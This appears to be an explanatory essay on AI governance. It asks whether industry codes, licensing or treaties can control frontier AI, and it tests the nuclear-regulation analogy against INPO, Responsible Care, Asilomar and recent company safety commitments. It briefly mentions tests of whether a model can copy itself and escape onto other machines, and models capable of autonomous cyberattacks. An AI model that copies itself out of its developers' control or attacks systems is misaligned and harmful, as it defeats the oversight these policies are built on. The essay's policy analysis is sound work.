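# Industry codes, licences and treaties for AI, and how far the comparison with nuclear weapons control holds

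## What is being compared, and the terms needed

AI governance is the rules and practices that limit how companies and states build, release and use artificial intelligence. Developers of frontier models, those at or near the most capable yet built, still set most of these limits for themselves, even though several now report dangerous capabilities in their own models. Critics want governments to license the development of such models, as they license nuclear power stations, or want states to agree limits by treaty, as they have for nuclear weapons. Others answer that AI has too little in common with either technology for the precedent to be useful, or that practices agreed within the industry can set adequate limits sooner and at less cost.

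### Three kinds of control

A voluntary code is a set of practices that firms adopt, alone or together, without a legal duty to do so. In AI the usual form is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Licensing is a legal rule that forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Treaty-style control means limits agreed between states, usually with inspection or other verification, meaning that one party checks whether another is keeping the agreement. The three differ in who writes the rule, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

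| | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | The firm, or several firms together | The firm, or an outsider it invites in | Criticism and lost trust; no legal penalty for the breach itself |
| Licensing | A legislature or a public agency | The agency, before the activity starts and usually afterwards too | Refusal, fines, or loss of the licence |
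| Treaty-style control | States, by negotiation | Other states, or an international body with inspectors | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions, or the collapse of the agreement |

Under an industry code, a firm can rewrite the rules it is supposed to follow. A licensing agency can stop a firm, provided the firm is within the country's reach. States normally have no higher authority that can stop them, so a treaty depends heavily on whether the parties can see what the others are doing and whether they still want the agreement.

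In practice these forms of control mix. A firm's own test can become a condition of a licence. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the U.S. Senate that a licensing agency should require tests for dangerous capabilities (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). His example was a test OpenAI had already used, of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other machines. Licences and treaties also overlap. A power reactor in a country without nuclear weapons normally needs a licence from the national regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also sends inspectors to check that nuclear material does not pass into a military programme (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes using all three forms in sequence. Companies would first voluntarily adopt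 parts of what an international agency might one day require, individual countries would then impose them, and the agency itself would come later. No such arrangement existed at the time.

### Models, weights and compute

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The numbers start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where they can reward success. This turns the text predictor into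 an assistant that can follow instructions or write working software.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Running the model doesn't change the weights; it uses them to compute an answer to the user's text, one token at a time. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access, so that they can monitor what customers do and cut them off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, and its developer can't cut off someone who is running a downloaded copy.

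Compute means both the computing work used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the chips that do this work. A common approximation puts the compute for the main stage of training at 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and the compute for running the model at 2 × *N* per token. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the training compute would be enough to produce some 30 billion such answers. Later training stages, and models that write out long reasoning before they answer, raise both figures, but the gap remains very large. Training a frontier model therefore takes a very large number of chips, while a single user running the finished weights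 needs far fewer.

Proposals to control AI through its chips treat them as a chokepoint, a necessary, scarce and controllable input that gives whoever controls it control of the activity. How long a chokepoint remains effective depends partly on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It also depends on distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Both affect the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Some writers call this interval an adaptation buffer, because society can use it to prepare defences.

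### How the nuclear comparison entered politics

The Senate hearing of May 2023 was about AI in general, and senators used nuclear examples several times. Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency issuing it should be able to take it away. Near the end, Peter Welch said more bluntly that an AI system should need a licence, as a reactor does, along with independent testing, and Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy."

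He had by then said that the agency should license any effort above a certain level of capability, set safety standards, and require audits by outside experts. Asked where the threshold should be, he said that an amount of compute would be the easiest measure, and that it would have to come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents. He also cited the IAEA as a precedent for international control.

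The other participants were less united than the exchange with Welch suggests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also favoured a licence, but his model was the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, resisted creating a new agency, and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. Senator Richard Durbin set aside the nuclear examples because the American government had been involved in nuclear technology from the start.

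On 22 May, OpenAI published its essay on superintelligence, by which it meant AI far more capable than any human-level system. In it, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" to inspect such systems, require audits, and restrict their deployment. They wanted no licences or audits for models below a high capability threshold.

Eight days later Altman joined Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement. It said the whole world should make it a priority to lower the chance that AI wipes out humanity, as it should with other dangers to entire societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories recommended no policy. Descriptions of the statement soon made the comparison stronger. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction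 Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and on 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the press that experts had declared AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023).

At the same press conference, Guterres welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, which he described as knowledge-based and having some regulatory powers (Fortune, 2023). He added that only member states could create such an agency, according to Seed Daily. In a speech to the Security Council that July, he also named the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections, as possible models (IISD).

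Some industry leaders' support for regulation weakened after 2023. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift in posture for some of them. Altman's endorsement of the reactor comparison shows that a leading developer once found licensing acceptable in principle, but it is weak evidence that the comparison is sound.

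### Several comparisons under one name

People often mean different things by "the nuclear analogy". Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, separates the claim that humanity has unleashed a great force and faces a defining moment from the claim that nuclear institutions offer practical lessons. One can accept either claim and reject the other.

A finer division comes from Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that explicitly use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, some of them from 2015 and 2016, and grouped them by the problem each was meant to solve:

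- **Early control of a new technology.** These authors study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Their cases include the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret and the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear work under an international body.
- **International security and strategy.** Here the borrowed material is Cold War theory: deterrence, stability between rivals, arms races. Scholars in this group tend to deny that competition in AI as a whole is an arms race, since AI has uses across the economy, and many prefer to speak of a technology race.
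- **International institutions and agreements.** The models are the IAEA and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, together with later arms control treaties.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newer work draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations, often alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Typical proposals would make a developer show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold, report incidents, and carry liability for large accidents.

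Hatz found the fourth group fairly optimistic, with much more doubt among writers on an "IAEA for AI". The 43 works are not a representative sample of expert opinion, because Hatz searched for publications in English that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations from it, which favours authors who think nuclear cases are worth learning from.

The domestic group also shows that "nuclear analogy" can refer to either nuclear power or nuclear weapons. A regulator of power stations permits an activity that society wants and tries to prevent accidents. Nuclear weapons control tries to stop most countries from having the weapons at all, chiefly by monitoring fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. Welch and Altman were talking about power stations, while the signatories of the extinction statement mentioned nuclear war as a measure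 of harm. OpenAI's essay falls somewhere between the two, because the IAEA's safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection, serve to detect the diversion of material, whereas national regulators like the NRC approve plants and restrict their operation. An international body that could limit the deployment of an AI model would therefore have powers over AI that the IAEA does not have over reactors.

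### When an analogy supports a policy

Whether a nuclear policy would work for AI depends on which similarities and differences affect that policy, not on how many there are. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, most of which have no bearing on any particular policy. For example, one listed difference is that AI can resemble human intelligence, which has no bearing on whether inspectors can count chips. But the list also notes that AI is becoming much cheaper, and this matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to control it through expensive hardware.

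An analogy supports a policy only if the new case has the feature that made the policy work. IAEA inspection works largely because nuclear weapons need special materials and, as Afina and Lewis point out, those materials leave measurable signatures, so even tiny traces can expose secret work. Anyone proposing similar inspections for AI has to name an input that is as hard to do without and as hard to hide. Reactor licensing depends instead on the plant being large and fixed in place, with a known operator who must apply before building it. A company training a frontier model in a big data centre resembles that operator in some respects, but a stranger who downloads the finished weights hardly does. The same analogy can therefore hold for one stage of a model's life and fail for the next.

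The test assumes that we know why a policy worked, which is hard to establish because nuclear history is a single run of events with no control group. Hatz reports that several of the reviewed authors admit this weakness. If an analogy fails the test, the policy may still be justified on other grounds, but the nuclear precedent no longer supports it.

Hatz accepts that copying a policy directly requires close similarity, but replies to critics of the analogy that a poor match can still be useful. It can supply concepts, as theories of deterrence give analysts terms to describe rivalry between states, including how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War pattern. It can widen the range of options, since governments in the 1940s seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy, and a proposal of that size for AI therefore has a precedent. It can also provide warnings, both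 from policies that failed at the time and from successful ones that turn out not to transfer.

This reply seems right, but the warnings need a similar test. A past failure is a reason for caution only where its cause could recur. On one reading that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If so, the lesson applies to an AI treaty that would freeze one country's lead, but much less to one that leaves the main rivals on equal terms.

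## When an industry can police itself

A firm that follows a voluntary code pays the full cost, but much of the benefit, such as public trust or fewer accidents, goes to the whole industry. Each firm would therefore like the others to follow the code while it saves the expense. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Some industries have largely solved it and others have not, and their records give some idea of what AI developers would need to solve it.

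### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms promise to run a slow and costly safety test before each release, and each then decides in private whether to keep the promise. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with firm A's listed first.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A defects** | 9, 2 | 3, 3 |

A earns more by skipping the test whatever B does: 9 instead of 6 if B runs it, and 3 instead of 2 if B skips it. B faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip the test and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both ran it.

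Whether a penalty changes the outcome depends on its expected value, which is its size multiplied by the chance of detection. Defecting gains a firm 3 when its rival complies and 1 when its rival defects, so an expected penalty above 3 makes compliance the better choice in both cases. The penalty itself must then exceed 6 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, or 30 if they catch one in ten.

With a weaker expected penalty of 2, a firm that breaks the code alone still earns 7, more than the 6 it would earn by complying. But if its rival already breaks the code, a firm earns 2 by complying and only 1 by breaking it too. One stable result is therefore that one firm complies and earns 2 while the other breaks the code and earns 7.

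Firms that face each other repeatedly may not need a penalty to comply with a code. Suppose each complies until it sees the other defect, and never complies after that. A firm that defects then gains an extra 3 once and loses 3 in every later round. If *d* is the weight a firm gives to the next round relative to the present one, complying is at least as good as defecting when 3*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 3, so *d* must be at least ½. If a breach stays hidden for one more round, *d* must be at least about 0.71. A code without sanctions can therefore last among patient firms that can see what the others do. A firm that expects the present round to settle the whole contest has little reason to follow the code.

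### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, gave his fellow chief executives the reason: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Joseph Rees quotes him in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of what followed the accident.

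He meant that an accident at the worst plant could close the best one. The economists Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that this fear was realistic because there are other ways to make electricity, so a frightened public could give up nuclear power altogether. Devanney adds a financial reason in *Why is INPO far more effective*, an opinion piece hostile to the reactor regulator, the NRC. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for reactor accidents, every reactor owner has to contribute if one owner's accident costs more than its own insurance covers, so the owners in effect insure each other. In the two-firm game, a shared loss of this kind by itself stops a firm from defecting only if the firm's own expected loss is above 3, but it gives all the other firms a reason to pay for inspectors.

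In 2010 an INPO inspection team had about 20 members. A third were INPO's own staff, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They studied data from the site for two weeks and then spent two weeks there, watching operators, maintenance crews and simulator exercises. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years and graded it from 1, the best, to 5.

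Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a closed room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. "We all want to be a one," an executive told Rees, as quoted by Taylor and Wolak. The meetings also affected what executives paid attention to. Michael Morris headed American Electric Power, which ran one nuclear station and dozens of other plants. He said he always knew what was going on at the two nuclear units but knew less about two of his coal units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

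Owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers owners for damage at their own sites, charges less for plants that INPO rates well. It also requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. By 2010 no owner had left INPO.

The case that established INPO's authority also shows its limits. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some operators slept on duty. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, and its president met the company's chief executive in private, but the problems continued. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987, more than two years after the first warning. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO criticised the management so harshly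 that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO could get executives removed, which few regulators can do, but only the NRC could legally close the plant.

INPO keeps its reports secret to encourage candour. At first it sent them to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these and concluded from their tactful language that the inspectors were "pulling their punches", because the utilities' chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt written criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its head, James Ellis, later said that this had made discussion more candid. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are strict enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has said that some inspections lacked rigour and that a body funded by the industry has a conflict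 of interest.

American reactors did improve. Taylor and Wolak report that the reactors delivered under 50 per cent of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Unplanned outages became rarer, especially at the plants most prone to them, and no other major accident followed. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also list changes at the NRC, mergers that put plants under fewer and more experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded reliable output. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

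The utilities also had less to gain from cheating than most firms do. Regulators set their prices, so a utility that cut corners couldn't keep much of the extra profit. In the game, this lowers the 9 towards 6. Taylor and Wolak warned that the temptation would grow as reactors began to sell power in open markets. In Texas during the summer of 2011, a plant that cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run could sell its power for up to $3,000, which gave its owner a strong reason to put off a safety shutdown. In a presentation on the institute, Ellis listed further advantages that other industries lack: the utilities served separate regions, used almost identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from each other's inspectors.

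### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had its own disaster in December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian producers launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American trade association adopted it in October 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

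Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required a continuing reduction of waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox observe that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves once a year. A board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

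*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) sets out two problems that theory predicts for such a programme, apart from ordinary free riding. Adverse selection means that the firms with the most to hide join for the good reputation it brings. Moral hazard means that a firm signs and then makes no effort, because nobody is checking. Some scholars, however, expected meetings, peer pressure and shared expertise to improve members' conduct even without penalties.

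King and Lenox tested both predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest were the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's yearly emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type in that year.

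Members polluted more than non-members in the same line of business, as adverse selection would predict, although they were also larger and better known. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, and they advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms. The data do support the claim that members improved no faster than non-members, in years when the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A later estimate, which covers 1988 to 2001 and corrects for which firms chose to join, is that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants.

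From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect. Neither result proves that the effect was zero. One likely explanation is that the auditors certified management systems, so they could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing waste without checking how much waste it had reduced.

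Other evidence is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined accidents at 2,963 plants before certification began, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li and Khanna) cites the result as evidence that self-regulation can improve members' performance. King himself became more positive, reporting in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. The American Chemistry Council's own figures, in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), include a 6 per cent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without a comparison group they can't show that the programme caused it.

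Barnett and King (2008) found that after a major crisis, an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other chemical firms than before, and that this harm shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation better than it reduced pollution. King and Lenox had anticipated that firms could protect a shared reputation by changing what people believe, an option that fishermen policing a shared fishery don't have because they need actual fish.

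### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a human gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter that asked biologists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers. Nobody could enforce this pause, but as far as anyone knows researchers kept to it.

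In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and for some work researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that paid for much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines, and universities that took its grants had to follow them. The NIH could also punish breaches. In 1981 it withdrew funding from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval.

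The purely voluntary stage lasted about two years, in a field whose members mostly knew each other and depended on the same source of money. It also came before the field had much of an industry. Genentech, the first well-known company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, and the guidelines did not bind firms that took no federal grants, although many followed them by choice. The case is good evidence that a small group of experts can quickly agree on a pause and keep to it until an agency takes over. Whether the pause would have survived commercial competition is unknown, because it never faced any. The participants also deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so they avoided the question on which governments were least likely to defer to scientists.

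### Five conditions, and how AI developers measure up

The three cases differ most in these respects:

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Recombinant DNA (Asilomar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Public could abandon every plant | Shared reputation | Fear of legislation for the whole field |
| Visible breaches | Peer inspectors on site | Self-assessment until 2005 | Published methods, close colleagues |
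| Few members | 26 utilities in 2010 | About 180 firms | A small research community |
| Credible sanction | Insurance, executives' jobs | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Loss of grants |
| Regulator in reserve | NRC could close a plant | Pollution agency did not enforce the code | NIH adopted the rules |

Three cases can't prove that all five conditions are necessary. INPO met all five at once, so we can't tell from its history which mattered most. Still, each condition corresponds to the size of the loss, the chance of detection, or the penalty in the two-firm game.

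AI developers share a fate, at least in the worst outcomes. The heads of rival laboratories signed the extinction statement of May 2023, and the disaster it describes would not spare a careful company. A smaller accident could still hurt them all, since voters who can't tell developers apart would probably want limits on all of them. But the utilities were afraid because the country could do without them. Taylor and Wolak contrast them with banks, which had less to fear because most people consider finance essential to the economy. As businesses and governments come to rely on AI, developers become more like the banks. An ordinary failure may also simply send one developer's customers to its rivals. Developers therefore have much less reason to stop each other's lesser breaches, where inspectors would have to start, than to prevent a catastrophe.

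Breaches are harder to see. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer shortened a test before release, or what it does with models that it uses only internally, although they can test a released model far more easily than a reactor and compare it with any safety framework the developer has published. INPO solved the equivalent problem by sending in engineers from other utilities, but AI companies have valuable secrets to protect from each other. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the American offshore regulator, Michael Bromwich, raised the same difficulty about an INPO for oil companies. Independent auditors bound to secrecy could get around it. One proposal that Hatz reviewed would have private auditors examine a developer's governance and security while a public body tests the most dangerous capabilities. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the auditors would need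 to measure results. AI has no agreed measure equivalent to pounds of toxic emissions, and King and Lenox note that their own study would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to report so much.

Self-policing looks easier in AI than in either industry if we consider only the number of firms, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, fewer than INPO had members. But a developer outside an AI code can go on building models, whereas a utility outside INPO still needed a licence to run a reactor. Some strong competitors are in China, under a different government, and others publish their models' weights. Having few members also creates a legal problem. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often prevents trade associations from imposing penalties, and an agreement among a few dominant firms to delay their products would look very much like a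 cartel.

Optimists can argue that insurers, large customers and the cloud companies that rent out chips could sanction a developer by refusing to deal with it if it lacked certification, much as a reactor owner outside INPO would have trouble getting insurance. The law also gives some force to promises. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, already acts against companies that make deceptive claims about their AI. A developer that advertised a safety test and skipped it might face such a case. But the threat of legal action also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, just as INPO's inspectors softened reports that others might read.

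The penalty would also have to be large, because the gain from defecting may be far greater than the 3 in the game. A company that believes an early lead will decide the contest gives later rounds almost no weight, so it has little reason to protect its reputation. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can even raise the risk by encouraging firms to release less mature systems sooner. But a developer that earns most of its money from long contracts with cautious businesses has reason to be patient. Which description fits depends on the company and on how close it thinks the decisive lead is.

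An industry may police itself better when a regulator is ready to step in. King and Lenox suspected that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations worked because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind it. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From 2004, the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it fundamentally flawed.

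American AI policy in mid-2026 offers mixed evidence on whether the state can back an industry code with a credible threat. According to BBB National Programs, a new executive order let developers voluntarily give the government limited access to frontier models before release. Then, on 12 June, the government took export control action over concern about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. This could be read as proof that the state already has such a threat, but it differs from the one nuclear utilities faced. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could tell a utility in advance what would get its plant closed, and it drew on the findings of the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations when it decided. An export control adopted within days of a new policy gives a developer no such guidance, and nothing ties it to whether the developer followed an industry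 code.

BBB National Programs concludes that AI needs independent self-regulation in addition to voluntary review. It has an interest in that conclusion because it runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, but it is right that sharing information with the government is different from having someone judge whether a company kept its word. The history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) suggests that self-regulation also needs a government regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was licensing reactors before INPO existed, and a utility that ignored its peers knew the NRC would hear about it.

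## What AI companies have promised and what they did

AI developers began making joint promises in 2023, with no regulator like the NRC to enforce them. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave the White House eight commitments. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, to report publicly on what their models can do, to study risks to society, and to support work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

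The July version of the White House commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that stayed a little behind the leaders could sign without taking on any obligations. In September the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House never created a way to monitor what the companies did.

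At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, which a few laws now require, and to state in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This went well beyond the White House text because keeping the promise could mean giving up a product, but each company set the level itself.

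### How a safety framework leads to a decision

In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model counts as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

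OpenAI's staff run automated tests on each new model, and slower expert studies where the results come near a threshold. Before release, a model rated High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company or be stolen. A group of senior employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process.

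On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

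OpenAI therefore gave up part of a product to comply with a threshold it had set before Astra existed. But the company also ran the tests and judged which safeguards were sufficient. It reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk would not rise much.

### What the companies could show

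Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole group settled the rest.

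| Date of signing | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| All | 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, and the best, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but that does not match the companies' individual scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

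A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well without describing how, and security is the area where it has the best reason to stay quiet. Some of the eleven companies also barely develop their own models, so the promise hardly applied to them. Still, five companies published something about their precautions, which suggests that most of the others could have said more without helping anyone steal their weights.

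Scoring companies by what they disclose can also make them look better than they are. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no image or sound models got full marks for labelling what such models produce. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers.

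The scores therefore measure what companies chose to disclose, not whether the promises changed their conduct. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July 2023 group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* also raises doubts about whether the promises changed what companies did. When FedScoop asked the 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their promises under the next president, only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

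### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can keep most of the White House commitments without giving up much. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a much more demanding promise, to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

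Anthropic defended the underlying idea in an essay that June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay at length. Anthropic argued that one developer stopping alone would change only who is in front, and that a slowdown that lets the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so too, in a way that each could verify.

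This is the same argument as the two-firm game, with the added claim that the public also loses when only the careful firm complies. Experience gives it some support. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a letter asking every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The objection to Anthropic's reasoning is that every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, as Felstead observes, so each can use the same argument to carry on. A pledge that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead also does not restrain anyone in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A company that withdraws a promise when it becomes hard to keep gives its rivals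 less reason to trust the next one.

Anthropic may well be right that a company would achieve little by stopping alone. If so, the public should not have relied on its original pledge, or on any similar promise in another company's framework. The argument supports an agreement with verification, or a law.

### The incidents of 2026 and who found them

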